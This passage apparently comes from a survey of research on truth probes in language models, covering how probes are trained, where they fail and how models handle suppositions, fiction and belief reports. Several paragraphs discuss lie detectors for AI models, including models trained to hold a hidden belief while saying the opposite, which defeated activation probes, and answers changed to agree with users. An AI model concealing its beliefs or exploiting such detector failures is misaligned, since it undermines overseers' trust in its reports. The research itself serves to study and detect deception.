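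Scores of 0 and 1 are only averages, and many ordinary statements score below 0 or above 1, so a score of 0.4 does not mean that the model is 40 per cent confident. A middling score could come from a claim the model is unsure about, or from a sentence unlike any the probe was trained on.

### The first truth probes and the trouble with "not"

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to do without labelled statements altogether. If people label the training statements, the probe may learn people's mistakes along with the truth. Their method, contrast-consistent search, relies on logic to do the work of labels. It takes a yes-no question, such as whether 22 + 59 = 237, and writes it out once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No". It subtracts the average activations of all the "Yes" versions from each "Yes" version,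 and does the same for "No", so that the difference between the two words themselves mostly disappears. It then looks for a direction that gives the two versions probabilities of being true, p⁺ and p⁻, with the smallest possible loss:

loss = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term penalises probabilities that don't add up to 1. The second penalises uncertainty, because a probe could satisfy the first term by assigning 0.5 to every statement. For the sum above, p⁺ = 0.1 and p⁻ = 0.8 give a loss of 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02, while two probabilities of 0.5 give 0.25.

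Across five models, the method answered 71.2 per cent of questions correctly on average. The models' own answers, adjusted for their bias towards one option, were correct 67.2 per cent of the time, and a logistic probe trained with labels reached 83.7 per cent. Burns and colleagues also tested the gap between what a model outputs and what it treats as true by putting wrongly answered questions before the real ones. The accuracy of one model's answers, UnifiedQA's, fell from 80.4 to 70.9 per cent, but the method's accuracy on the same model did not drop (it went from 82.1 to 83.8).

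But the loss is just as low for p⁺ = 0.8 and p⁻ = 0.1, so it doesn't determine which end of the direction is "true". Worse, other properties besides truth also belong to exactly one of "Yes" and "No". If every question came with a user's opinion, "agrees with the user" would satisfy the loss perfectly. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) argues that subtracting the averages removes the most prominent difference between the two versions, and that the original method then assumes, perhaps wrongly, that the next most prominent difference is knowledge.

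Azaria and Mitchell returned to using labels, training a small neural network on the activations for five topics and testing it on the sixth. On the model OPT-6.7b, the network's accuracy averaged 71 per cent at the best layer, ranging from about 81 per cent for cities and companies down to 61 per cent for animals. When the model was given a few labelled examples and asked outright, it was right 54 per cent of the time, little better than guessing. So the activations held information that the model's answers did not reveal.

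In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) rebuilt this probe for the larger LLaMA 30b and found the weakness with negated sentences. Probes trained only on affirmative sentences about other topics classified 37 to 41 per cent of negated scientific facts correctly. They then trained new probes on affirmative versions of the test facts, plus 550 negated sentences about companies, but accuracy rose only to between 53 and 60 per cent.

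Scoring below 50 per cent is a useful clue, because a probe that had learned nothing would score about 50. Marks and Tegmark suggest that such a probe may have picked up on close association, as between Paris and France. In a simplified version, give each statement +1 or −1 for truth and +1 or −1 for whether its terms belong together, and let the probe count association double:

| Statement | Truth | Association | Probe: truth + 2 × association |
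|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | +1 | +1 | +3 |
| Paris is in Spain | −1 | −1 | −3 |
| Paris is not in France | −1 | +1 | +1 |
| Paris is not in Spain | +1 | −1 | −1 |

If positive scores mean "true", this probe classifies both affirmative sentences correctly and both negated ones incorrectly. When a probe is trained on statements together with their opposites, association no longer helps it separate true from false, and Marks and Tegmark found that this training improved generalisation. Their probes also generalised better in larger models. In LLaMA-2-13B and 70B, probes trained only on comparisons of numbers correctly classified more than 95 per cent of statements about Spanish vocabulary.

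Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is universal*, answered the objection about negation more fully. They used two directions where earlier probes had used one, which allows for a signal that reverses in negated sentences, and classified simple statements with 94 per cent accuracy. Negation alone is therefore no longer a good reason to reject truth probes. The published version of Levinstein and Herrmann's paper (2025) nevertheless keeps its title and verdict. Their broader worry was that a probe trained on labels may detect anything that happens to correlate with truth in its training set.

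Marks and Tegmark also tested whether the model uses the truth direction. They added directions learned from statements about cities to the activations of false statements about Spanish words, then asked the model whether the statements were true. On their scale, 0 means the change had no effect and 1 means the model accepted the false statements as firmly as true ones. In LLaMA-2-13B, the difference-of-means direction scored 0.85, compared with 0.33 for logistic regression and 0.31 for contrast-consistent search, although all three sorted these statements into true and false about equally well. Subtracting the difference-of-means direction from true statements, to make the model reject them, scored 0.97.

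This is good evidence that the direction affects the model's verdicts, but weaker evidence that it represents truth. A direction trained on nonfactual text with likely or unlikely endings still scored 0.70 for false statements. True statements in this vocabulary set are nearly always more probable than false ones, so raising probability would have much the same effect as raising truth. Running the intervention on negated vocabulary statements, where the true ones are usually less probable, would distinguish the two.

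### Why a model would encode truth at all

Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, built a toy world in which keeping track of what is true helps a network, unlike in Andreas's toy encyclopedia. They start from the idea that true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones. For example, a writer who calls the moon landing a hoax is more likely than most to add that the earth is flat, so a model that registers the first falsehood can better predict the second.

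To support this, they looked at 2,913 news articles in which annotators had marked events as certainly true or certainly false. Two events from the same article were both marked false about twice as often as chance would predict. The evidence is rough, because an event can be labeled false even when the article correctly says it didn't happen.

Each training example in the toy world has a subject, an attribute, a second subject and a second attribute, as in "France, Paris, Churchill, British". In a share ρ of the examples both attributes are correct, and in the rest both are random. A model that has seen "France, Rome" should therefore stop relying on its memory when it comes to Churchill. If there are very many possible attributes, noticing this saves the model, on average,

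H₂(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ)

bits of prediction error on the second attribute. That is a whole bit when half the examples are true, but only about 0.08 when 99 per cent are.

When 99% of the training examples were true (ρ = 0.99), a one-layer transformer memorised the correct attributes within the first 1,000 batches. For thousands of batches, it kept predicting them whether the opening was true or false. At around batch 7,500, true and false examples abruptly became separable by a linear probe. At about the same time, the model's predictions of the memorised attributes became less confident after a false opening. When every training example was true, this network never developed the linear separation.

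Ravfogel and colleagues also worked out how the simplest version of the model distinguishes true pairs from false ones. The model adds what it has stored for the subject and for the attribute. For a correct pair such as France and Paris, parts of the two cancel, leaving a shorter vector than for France and Rome. A normalisation step then scales every vector to the same length, which magnifies what remains in the shorter ones. A straight line can separate the true pairs from the false ones only after this step. The step also makes the model's next prediction more confident after a true pair.

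They say that this is one possible mechanism and that real models need not use it. They tested two of its consequences in Llama 3 8B, using statements about which language a person speaks. A linear classifier separated true from false statements with over 95 per cent accuracy in all the middle and last layers. The model also gave the correct answer a probability about 4.5 times lower after two false sentences than after two true ones. They then took the difference between the average true and average false activations at layer 11, multiplied it by three, and added it while the model was processing the misleading text. The probability of the correct answer tended to recover.

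The intervention shows that the direction affects the model's predictions, but it also makes a probe's score harder to interpret. In the toy world, the encoding helps the model because it indicates what kind of text the model is processing. A low score could therefore mean that the model treats the statement as false, or partly that it has registered the surrounding text as unreliable. The toy world also defines the true attribute as the one that appears most often with its subject. If most of its text had given Sydney as the capital of Australia, the network would have encoded Sydney as true.

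### What a probe may be reading instead

A probe that seems to detect truth might instead be detecting probability, since true sentences are often the likelier ones. Negated statements help to distinguish the two. After "The city of Paris is not in", LLaMA-2-70B gives "France" a higher probability than any other country, which makes the sentence false. When Marks and Tegmark trained probes purely on likely and unlikely text, the probes did worse than chance on sets of negated statements like this one, so truth probes that succeed on those sets are not just detecting probability.

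von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, tested other rivals by building sets of answers in which the rival property and truth point in opposite directions. In the first, earlier questions in the prompt have wrong answers, because a scoring rule rewards them, so a wrong answer becomes the probable one. In the second, the prompt describes a character who privately holds a false belief, such as that 7 × 6 = 13. In the third, the user asks for 7 + 6 in square brackets, and the probe has to rank the correct but disobedient "(13)" above the obedient but wrong "[11]". These are AUROC values for Llama 3.3 70B:

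| What the probe was trained on | Wrong answer more probable | Character believes wrong answer | Wrong answer obeys the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements, affirmative and negated, in a chat | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| Statements after instructions to be honest or untruthful | 0.588 | 1.000 | 0.069 |
| Replies to the follow-up question "Did you lie?" | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
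| Statements as in the first row, plus orders to answer wrongly | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The probe in the first row is closest to Marks and Tegmark's method, and it does not confuse probability with truth. Its score of 0.105 in the last column means that it nearly always ranked wrong answers that followed instructions above correct ones. Developers train assistants both to be truthful and to follow instructions, so the two go together in ordinary chats, and a probe can learn either. The last row is von Klinski and colleagues' own probe. They added yes-no questions to its training data in which the prompt tells the model to give the wrong answer, and labelled the answers by their truth alone. They note that its perfect scores are not very surprising, because they designed the training data to remove these particular confusions.

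A probe may also track what fits the preceding text. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues told a model to pretend to be a dishonest person, then gave it true and false statements. Probes that had worked well on ordinary statements scored about 0.55. Schouten and colleagues (2025) likewise found that truth representations are sensitive to context. In Lampinen and colleagues' *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026), the readings flipped after the model was told that today is opposite day.

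The hardest alternative to rule out is that a probe detects what most people say rather than what the model treats as true. Marks and Tegmark concede that their simple, uncontroversial statements cannot distinguish "true" from "commonly believed". TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tempt people into popular errors, offers a partial check because the common answer is often wrong. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) trained probes on it and got AUROC values of 0.39 to 0.66 on three other sets of questions. Each set contained a signal for correctness, but the signals lay along different directions. Training on several sets together raised Mistral-7B from 0.39 to 0.81 but hardly helped GPT-2, a small, old model. These results suggest that avoiding a popular error and getting a plain fact right don't automatically share a direction, and that a probe trained only on plain facts may be poor at telling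 them apart from things people often say.

### How far truth probes transfer

Ying and colleagues offer the most useful way to reconcile the good results with the bad. They trained probes for Llama 3.3 70B on five kinds of truth: definitions, facts about the world, logic, ethics, and truths within fiction, such as that Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor. A probe trained on any one kind worked well on the others, but all of them failed on answers that the model had changed to agree with a user. A single probe trained on all these cases together did well on each. So when a probe fails to transfer, the model may still have a general truth direction that the probe missed because its training data was too narrow. Ying and colleagues conclude that models have some truth directions that apply to nearly all subjects, some that apply to only one, and others in between.

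A probe that gives "Frodo carried the One Ring" and "Water boils at 100°C" similar scores is measuring more than truth about the real world. It may be measuring whether a statement is correct by the standard that applies to it. That differs from belief and would fail the requirement that what is believed be kept separate from what is imagined.

In their steering experiments, adding a direction specific to one subject made the model more confident in correct answers on that subject, while adding the general direction made it slightly worse. The general direction therefore met the uniformity requirement that Herrmann and Levinstein set for belief, but only the specific directions met the use requirement. Marks and Tegmark's direction did better on both, but they tested older models, which only had to label simple statements as true or false.

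Other recent work has found mixed results on how robust these probes are. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) tested probes on medical questions. Changing the register left the truth direction largely intact, but negation and switching to a different collection of questions caused real failures. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) reaches a more negative conclusion, that these representations depend on superficial resemblance. Alpman (2026), in *Train Once, Transfer Where?*, moved probes between six models from four families, using only unlabelled text to match one model's activations to another's. Probes built from differences of means transferred best, and did at least as well as logistic regression tuned on the original model.

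In *Did you lie?*, the largest comparison, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) tested four lie detectors, two of them probes, on 31 models with up to a trillion parameters. When a prompt got the models to lie, every detector worked better on more capable models. But when they trained 13 models to hold a hidden belief and say the opposite, both probes got much worse. Only a judge that could read the models' written reasoning still did well, at 82 per cent. It had an advantage, because they had used the same reasoning to verify the hidden beliefs. They conclude that current detectors can't support high-confidence claims about what a model believes. That seems right for a model trained to conceal something, but it matters less for the tour guide test, which compares readings from one model before, during and after a game.

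### What a careful tester adds

A classifier that sees only the statements' words, not the model's activations, provides a baseline for probes. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) ran one on Marks and Tegmark's data and found it close to chance on most sets, so wording explains little of those probes' accuracy within a set. The same kind of classifier, trained on "larger than" statements and tested on "smaller than" ones, got every answer wrong because the cues it had learned were reversed. The baseline for a transfer test can therefore be far below 50 per cent.

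The tester should also check which facts the model has learned. Von Klinski and colleagues asked each question five times under the ordinary assistant prompt and discarded those that the model did not answer correctly. Some statements have no settled status for the model, but a probe with only two categories will still score them. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) adds a third category for statements the model has no information about.

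The invented bridge falls into that category until the notice from the highways office appears. Nearly all truth probes are trained on lasting facts stored in a model's weights, but the facts about the bridge come from the conversation. Before trusting the probe's score for the bridge, the tester should check that the probe separates correct from incorrect claims about other facts given in the conversation, such as a library's closing time on a second notice.

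During the game, she should also score a few plain, unrelated statements, such as "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Spain". If the bridge claim rises from 0.10 to 0.80 and these stay where they were, the change is specific to the bridge claim. If both Paris statements rise by the same amount, the game has shifted the whole scale. Recalibrating inside the game corrects for this, but it can also hide a real change. On opposite day, for example, the average scores for true and false statements swap, and recalibrating would swap them back and hide the reversal. Reporting the scores on both the old scale and the new one is safer.

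A new probe is needed after any change to a model's weights, because further training can rotate the truth direction. In one of the models that Sturgeon and colleagues retrained, the cosine between the old and new directions was only 0.58, where 1 would mean no rotation. They fitted a new probe to each retrained model and checked that the old probe gave similar results.

Finally, the tester can use several probes trained on different data, including one whose training data includes orders to answer wrongly, and check whether they agree. Passing the known tests is not enough. On Google's Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe passed all three of von Klinski and colleagues' tests almost perfectly, but it scored 0.171 when the true and false answers both followed a prompt that set up a character with mistaken beliefs. Nobody has yet identified what the probe was reading in that case.

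## Content that is supposed, narrated or reported but not asserted

"The bridge is open" can follow "suppose that", appear in a novel, or follow "Mary believes that". The writer doesn't assert it in any of these cases. To handle such content, a model has to reason from it without counting it as fact. It could fail at the reasoning, or reason well and then count the content as fact. Most experiments look for only one of these faults.

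### Probable, impossible and inconceivable events

Some content is easy to recognise as fiction because it could not happen. A model that can tell that dragons do not sit on bridges can separate much fantasy from fact without any other clue. Lepori, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Is This Just Fantasy?*, looked for this ability in the activations of models from four families, with up to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). Their sentences differed by only a word or two. Chilling a drink with ice is probable, chilling it with snow is improbable, and chilling it with fire is impossible because it would break a law of nature. "Chilling a drink using yesterday" is inconceivable, because yesterday is not the kind of thing that can chill a drink.

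Lepori and colleagues looked for what separates two of these categories by applying the difference-of-means method to activations at the full stop in pairs of sentences. They call the resulting direction a modal difference vector. A vector for probable versus impossible events classifies a new pair correctly when the probable sentence lies further along it than the impossible one. They tested the vectors on three other collections of sentences, some with new reasons for impossibility. For example, being born with wings breaks a law of biology, while the impossible sentences used to build the vectors described events that break laws of physics.

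A simpler method would be to use the probability a model assigns to each sentence, since impossible events should make unlikely text. In models with at least 2 billion parameters, the vectors matched or beat sentence probability on every pair of categories tested. Sentence probability did badly on pairs designed to make it fail. For example, "The scientific research was funded by the microscope" makes no sense, but microscopes and research are often mentioned together, whereas a traveler funding research is merely unusual. The vectors sorted these pairs reliably. In models below 2 billion parameters, the vectors did worse, and sentence probability was better at telling probable events from inconceivable ones.

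The distinctions also emerged in the same order whether Lepori and colleagues compared small models with large ones, early layers with late ones, or early stages of training with later ones. Models first separated inconceivable events from all the others, then probable events from impossible ones, then probable from improbable, and finally improbable from impossible. Young children also have difficulty telling improbable events from impossible ones.

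People do not always agree about what is possible, and the vectors partly captured this. Lepori and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict people's answers from a sentence's position along three of the vectors, and another to predict them from sentence probability. These are some results for Gemma-2-9B:

| "Someone is about to ..." | Share of people who called it possible | Predicted from the vectors | Predicted from sentence probability |
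|---|---|---|---|
| stay awake for 5 hours | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.59 |
| stay awake for 5 days | 0.53 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| stay awake for 5 years | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.60 |
| clean a cloud | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.57 |

Some evidence suggests that the vectors affect what a model writes. Gemma-2-2B normally continued "Someone measured the furniture using a" with "tape measure" or "ruler". When the experimenters steered it towards the impossible, its continuations included "telescope" and "microscope". Lepori and colleagues call this evidence preliminary, and many of the steered continuations were just odd.

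The vectors classify the events that sentences describe, which doesn't establish whether anyone is asserting them. "The bridge is open" should be classified as probable whether it appears in a traffic report, a novel or a supposition, because open bridges are ordinary. Realistic novels, lies and most suppositions describe events that could easily happen. People also sincerely assert impossible things, such as having built a perpetual motion machine. A model could therefore classify every event correctly and still not represent that the open bridge is merely supposed.

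### How a premise moves the truth score

Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, studied how far reading one statement, such as that a bridge is open, changes what a model treats as true about others. They put a premise before a hypothesis and used probes to read whether the model treated the hypothesis as true. They point out that a model could reason from whatever the text affirms, or it could rely on its own view of the premise and ignore what the text says about it.

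One set of premises described pictures the model was not given. For example, the prompt stated that the description "Four children are playing in some water" was correct, and the hypothesis was that the children are wet. Another set came from school science, where the model might be able to answer without the premises. In one example, the premises included the fact that New York is in the northern hemisphere, and the hypothesis was an answer to the question of when New York has its shortest days.

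The measure of a premise's influence is the premise effect, the change in the probe's probability for the hypothesis h when the text affirms the premise q:

PE = p(h; q⁺) − p(h)

Four error scores compare other changes in the probe's output with the change produced by the premise (PE). In an invented example, the hypothesis is that a coach can cross the river and the premise is that the bridge is open. The probe gives the hypothesis 0.50 on its own and 0.80 after the premise, so PE is 0.30. It gives 0.65 after random characters, 0.56 after a remark about the weather in another country, and 0.60 after a statement that the premise is incorrect.

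| Score | Calculation | What a high score means | In the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| E1 | Change caused by random characters, divided by PE | Gibberish moves the reading | 0.15 / 0.30 = 0.50 |
| E2 | Change caused by an unrelated premise, divided by PE | Irrelevant remarks move the reading | 0.06 / 0.30 = 0.20 |
| E3 | Change caused by denying the premise, divided by PE, or 0 if it goes the opposite way to PE | The model does not take the text at its word | 0.10 / 0.30 = 0.33 |
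| E4 | Difference between affirming and denying the premise, divided by PE | The model does not rely on its own view of the premise | 0.20 / 0.30 = 0.67 |

E1, E2 and E4 ignore the direction of the change. E3 and E4 penalise opposite policies, so no model can score zero on both, and the best possible total is 1.

On the science questions, a difference-of-means probe for Llama 2 7B, trained on statements without premises, gave hypotheses an average reading of 0.49 when they stood alone, 0.71 after a supporting premise and 0.31 after a contradicting one. So the output of a probe trained on isolated statements still shifts in the right direction when a premise comes first. But gibberish moved the readings about two thirds as far as a relevant premise did (E1 = 0.68), and an unrelated premise almost four fifths as far (E2 = 0.79). Training the probe on statements with premises reduced these scores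 only to 0.51 and 0.61.

The same probe had an E3 of 0.20 and an E4 of 1.28, so its readings depended much more on what the text affirmed than on any view the model already had of the premise. Schouten and colleagues also compared the base version of another model, OLMo 7B, with the version trained to follow instructions. In its later layers, the instruction-trained version tended more to treat the text as true. They suggest that such training makes a model more likely to represent earlier statements as true, even against its own evaluation. They also looked for a layer where a probe could sort true from false without being influenced by the premises, but did not seem to find one. Such a layer would have been a good place to look for beliefs that stay the same while the model considers other ideas.

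To test whether the premise's position along the truth direction matters, experimenters moved the representation of an affirmed premise towards "false" in layers 8 to 14 of Llama 2 13B. They moved it by the distance between the average true statement and the average false one. Hypotheses that followed from the premise became less probable, by about ten percentage points at most, and hypotheses that contradicted it became more probable. The model's representation of the premise as true therefore has a limited effect on the next step in its reasoning.

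The prompt stated outright that these premises were correct, so they were not suppositions. A model that believed them was updating on testimony, as it should if it trusts the source. The informative comparison would put "suppose that" before the same premise and later withdraw the supposition. The models are also old and small. Still, the effect of gibberish is a good reason for caution about probe readings taken during a story or a game, since almost any preceding text may shift them.

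### Reasoning from premises the model knows to be false

Suppositions often contradict what a model already knows. Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder (2025), in *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning*, ask in which country the Eiffel Tower would stand if Paris were in Italy. To answer "Italy", a model has to set aside its knowledge that Paris is in France but still use its knowledge that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris. It can go wrong by ignoring the supposition and answering "France", or by relying so heavily on the prompt that it applies the supposition where it is irrelevant.

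Yamin and colleagues tested this by giving GPT-4o and GPT-5 a causal claim and then asking whether one event causes another, so guessing would be right half the time. When the claim agreed with common knowledge, the models were right at least 90 per cent of the time. When it added something new, accuracy fell to between 60 and 75 per cent. One such claim was that heavy rain makes a boy called Timmy eat vegetables, and the question was whether rain improves his health. When the claim contradicted common knowledge, accuracy was close to 50 per cent. In one case, the claim was that heavy rain makes deserts expand, and the question was whether heavy rain promotes the growth of cacti.

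The last result is hard to interpret. A person who hears that rain spreads deserts, and is then asked about cacti, may not know whether to play along or answer from what she knows. The models' answers may have wavered because of the same ambiguity, rather than because the models cannot reason within a supposition. Yamin and colleagues suspect that post-training contributes, because it rewards agreement with known facts. To rule that out, they trained small networks from scratch on an invented set of facts, then trained them further on suppositions. In these networks, the further training often damaged memory of the original facts.

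Joishy, Balappanawar and colleagues (2025), in *Flying Pigs, FaR and Beyond*, explicitly told 11 models to reason only from the stated premises and to ignore whether these were factually correct. Many of the arguments used nested categories, such as Siamese cats, cats and felines, which allowed the same logical form to lead to a true or a false conclusion. Across six sets of problems, the models were right 72 per cent of the time when the content agreed with their prior knowledge, but only 58 per cent when it did not.

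Longer chains of reasoning did not widen this gap, so the models were not just losing track of the steps. The gap was small for simple argument forms, such as "if A then B; A; therefore B", and exceeded 30 percentage points for two forms that involve negation. People have a similar weakness, called belief bias, which is a tendency to judge an argument by whether they believe its conclusion. The models included GPT-4o and o3-mini, and today's models are much stronger, so the size of the gap may have changed.

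Joishy and colleagues halved the gap, to 7 points, by asking the model whether the statement was true before asking it to reason. They think this works because the model acknowledges the conflict and can then set its knowledge aside. That would fit the idea that a mind can use a label to keep pretence separate from belief, since the answer "this is false" becomes part of the text and later tokens can attend to it. But the extra question may just indicate to the model that the person asking knows the premise is false and does not need correcting.

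In both studies, the models' knowledge interfered with what they were asked to suppose. A leak is the reverse, where a supposition changes what the model counts as fact. A model that keeps treating Paris as French when asked to suppose it is Italian is not at risk of believing the supposition, so poor scores on these tests are weak evidence of leaks. Good scores would not rule leaks out either, because neither study tested whether the models still placed Paris in France afterwards.

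Such a follow-up question would have to be chosen with care, because some of a supposition's content is meant as fact. Someone who hears "If John flies to London, his sister will pick him up" can conclude that John has a sister, whether or not he flies. Linguists call this a presupposition, meaning something the speaker takes for granted. Sometimes a presupposition holds only under the condition in the "if" clause. A listener who hears "If John is a scuba diver, he will bring his wetsuit" may conclude only that John has a wetsuit if he dives.

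Azin, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Presupposition and Reasoning in Conditionals*, asked 120 people and four models, including GPT-5, to rate how likely the presupposed content was in 90 such sentences. People combined general likelihood with cues from the sentence and its context. The models followed this pattern to varying degrees, and those with the most human-like ratings often explained them incoherently. The finding about explanations is less secure, because another model graded them and human checkers agreed with only 79 per cent of its verdicts. A test of leaks should therefore ask about what the "if" clause supposes. Given "If the bridge is open, the ferryman's daughter will drive over", a model can conclude without error that the ferryman has a daughter, but it is mistaken if it concludes that the bridge is open.

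### Using a false fact without believing it

*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (Sutradhar and Roger, 2026) provides the most direct evidence that a model can reason from a claim without believing it. Sutradhar and Roger wanted to train a model to believe whatever the prompt presents as a fact, and they needed a baseline from before that training. They gave an unmodified Qwen3-8B false facts in a tagged part of the system prompt, the instructions that come before a conversation. They then gave it tasks that depended on those facts, such as repairing a program or estimating a quantity several steps removed from them.

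When the unmodified model went along with a false claim, it almost always cited the prompt as its source, in its answer or in its written reasoning. On simple questions, it presented the false claim as its own knowledge only 9 per cent of the time. This resembles a treasurer drawing up a budget on an assumption she doubts, but in both cases the text is not conclusive evidence of what its writer believes.

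Sutradhar and Roger therefore also examined the activations with a tool called the Jacobian lens, which translates activations in the middle layers into the words they push the model towards. They counted how often words such as "false", "wrong" and "mistaken", or their Chinese equivalents, came up. In the unmodified model, these words came up much more often when the prompt contained a false fact than when it contained none, so the model's activations represented the fact as false.

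The unmodified model seldom wrote answers that treated the false fact as true, so for this measurement the experimenters had it read answers from a version they had trained to accept such facts. This makes the evidence less direct, because the model may have been reacting to someone else's false statements rather than using a claim while doubting it. But the experimenters got similar results when they took readings from the prompt alone, before any answer.

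The lens also depends on a claim contradicting something the model learned in training. It can show that a model rejects a false claim about a well-known subject, but a supposition like "the bridge is open" contradicts nothing the model learned. The model would have to keep track of where that supposition came from, and the absence of words like "wrong" in its activations would not show whether it had.

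### Invented cities, drugs and words

In *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025) studied how 21 models handle two kinds of fictional claims that contradict no facts. Some came from well-known fiction, for example that Bikini Bottom is in the Pacific Ocean or that a snozzberry is a type of berry. Others were about things a program had made up, such as the city of Norminsk in Jamoates or a drug called Alumil that treats "reticers". Dies and colleagues counted all these claims as neither true nor false in the real world, including those that are correct within their story.

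The models' probabilities suggest that the well-known fiction was more familiar to them than the new inventions, but less familiar than false statements about real things. One such false statement, "Palembang is in the Dominican Republic", combines the names of two real places.

In the main experiment, a model read 100 invented statements on one subject and then judged a true statement on the same subject. It could answer that the statement was true, false or neither. Dies and colleagues counted a retraction whenever a model had called the statement true without the preceding list but did not do so after it. These are the median retraction rates for two of the three subjects:

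| What the model read first | Cities | Word definitions |
|---|---|---|
| New inventions modelled on the spelling of real statements | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| New inventions modelled on the spelling of fiction | 0.53 | 0.67 |
| Well-known fiction | 0.27 | 0.34 |
| Well-known fiction, only what is correct in the story | 0.17 | 0.29 |

After a hundred statements about invented places like Norminsk, a typical model stopped endorsing about half of the true statements about real cities that it had accepted before. This is a large effect, but the models only became less willing to call facts true; they did not start to accept inventions as facts. The list may have led them to answer as if the questions were about an invented world. Ravfogel and colleagues similarly found that false sentences made a model less confident of a correct answer. Because "false" and "neither" were counted together, the result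 doesn't show whether the models rejected the true statements or only declined to commit themselves.

The retractions tended to involve ambiguous names (there is a Lima in Ohio as well as in Peru), rare words, technical terms and borderline classifications, such as whether a violin is "a string". A model's knowledge of such facts was probably weak to begin with.

Dies and colleagues also ran a version of the experiment with probes and found far fewer retractions, below 2 per cent for cities, 4 per cent for drugs and 8 per cent for words. In this version, the models never read the list of inventions. Instead, the experimenters relabelled the invented statements as true in the probe's training data, retrained the probe, and checked whether it still classified real truths as true. The low rates show that the activations are arranged so that a probe can group inventions with truths without misclassifying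 many of the truths. They don't show what happens to the activations when a model reads a list of inventions, so they can't establish that the models' beliefs stayed the same while their answers changed.

One could train a truth probe in the ordinary way and apply it to "Surat is in India" twice, once alone and once after a list of a hundred invented places. If the probe's score held steady while the model's answer changed from "true" to "neither", the list would have changed only what the model says. Lampinen and colleagues have run a related experiment with stories placed before factual questions, but nobody seems to have tried this with lists of invented places.

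### What a speaker believes

"Mary believes that the bridge is open" can be true while the bridge is shut. A model has to attribute the belief to Mary and keep it separate from what it treats as true. Suzgun, Gur and colleagues (2024), in *Belief in the Machine*, argue that researchers had neglected this basic distinction between fact, belief and knowledge in favor of more complex tests of how models reason about other minds. Their benchmark, KaBLE, has 13,000 questions across 13 tasks.

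James Zou, one of the study's leaders, gives an example in Stanford's *Why AI still struggles to tell fact from belief* (2025). A user tells ChatGPT that he believes humans use only 10 per cent of their brains, then asks what fraction he believes they use. The right answer is 10 per cent, but the model tends to reply that the idea is a myth, without acknowledging that the user believes it.

The published version of the study covers 24 models. Nature Asia's *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025) summarises its results. "Newer" models are GPT-4o, released in May 2024, and those released after it.

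| | Newer models | Older models |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in checking true statements | 91.1% | 84.8% |
| Accuracy in checking false statements | 91.5% | 71.5% |
| How much less likely to acknowledge a false belief than a true one, "I believe that ..." | 34.3% | 38.6% |
| Loss of accuracy when the belief is false, "Mary believes that ..." | 1.6% | 15.5% |

Zou attributes this to models lacking a complete and consistent picture of the person they are talking to. The last two rows of the table suggest a different emphasis, at least for the newer models, which had almost no trouble attributing a false belief to Mary. Attributing one to the user requires the same inference, but the user is present and can be corrected. Developers train assistants to correct mistakes, and that habit may be strong enough that the models correct the user instead of answering the question.

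To check, the user could add that he knows scientists reject the idea and is asking only what he himself believes. If the models then answered "10 per cent", they could represent his belief all along. If they still refused, Zou's explanation would be more plausible. He reports that models designed for reasoning also have the problem. This shows that extra reasoning alone does not fix it, but does not settle which explanation is right.

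Either way, the models treated a question about what the user believes as a question about what is true. They did not adopt his false belief, so this fault in handling belief reports is nearly the opposite of agreeing with a mistaken user.

*Assertion and Belief* (Zheng, Cao and colleagues, 2026) discusses a puzzle that the philosopher G. E. Moore described in 1942. It would be absurd to say "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is," even though both halves could be true, since it often rains without a given person believing it. The usual explanation is that anyone who asserts something implies that they believe it, so the second half of the sentence denies what the first half implied.

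Zheng and colleagues tested Claude Haiku 5.5 and 11 models with downloadable weights. They told each model that a woman called Robin had sincerely said, for example, "The side gate is closed, but I don't believe that", and asked whether this made sense. With one exception, the models ranked such sentences as people do, below ordinary sentences and above outright contradictions. Rewording the sentences did not make any model family more willing to accept them, so the models had not simply memorised a string of words.

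The next test kept the sentence the same but changed what Robin was doing. A teacher asks pupils to read a line from a worksheet and add a comment. Robin reads out "The side gate is closed" and adds that she doesn't believe it. This makes sense, because someone who reads a line aloud does not vouch for it. The reading frame raised acceptance by 53 percentage points when the models reasoned before answering, and by 40 when they did not. The gains for an ordinary sentence were only 6 and 15 points. When Robin instead said "It's my turn, but I don't believe that", none of which came from the worksheet, the changes were −4 and 10 points. So most models responded to the difference between asserting a sentence and reading it out.

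Zheng and colleagues then asked how the models arrive at these judgments. If a listener understands Robin by thinking about what she would say in different situations, her conclusions should follow a rule:

L(s | u) ∝ P(s) × S(u | s)

Here L(s | u) is the probability the listener gives to situation s after hearing the utterance u, P(s) is how likely s was beforehand, and S(u | s) is how likely a speaker in that situation is to say u. If S(u | s) is zero, L(s | u) must be zero too, so a listener should never explain a remark by a situation in which she thinks nobody would make it.

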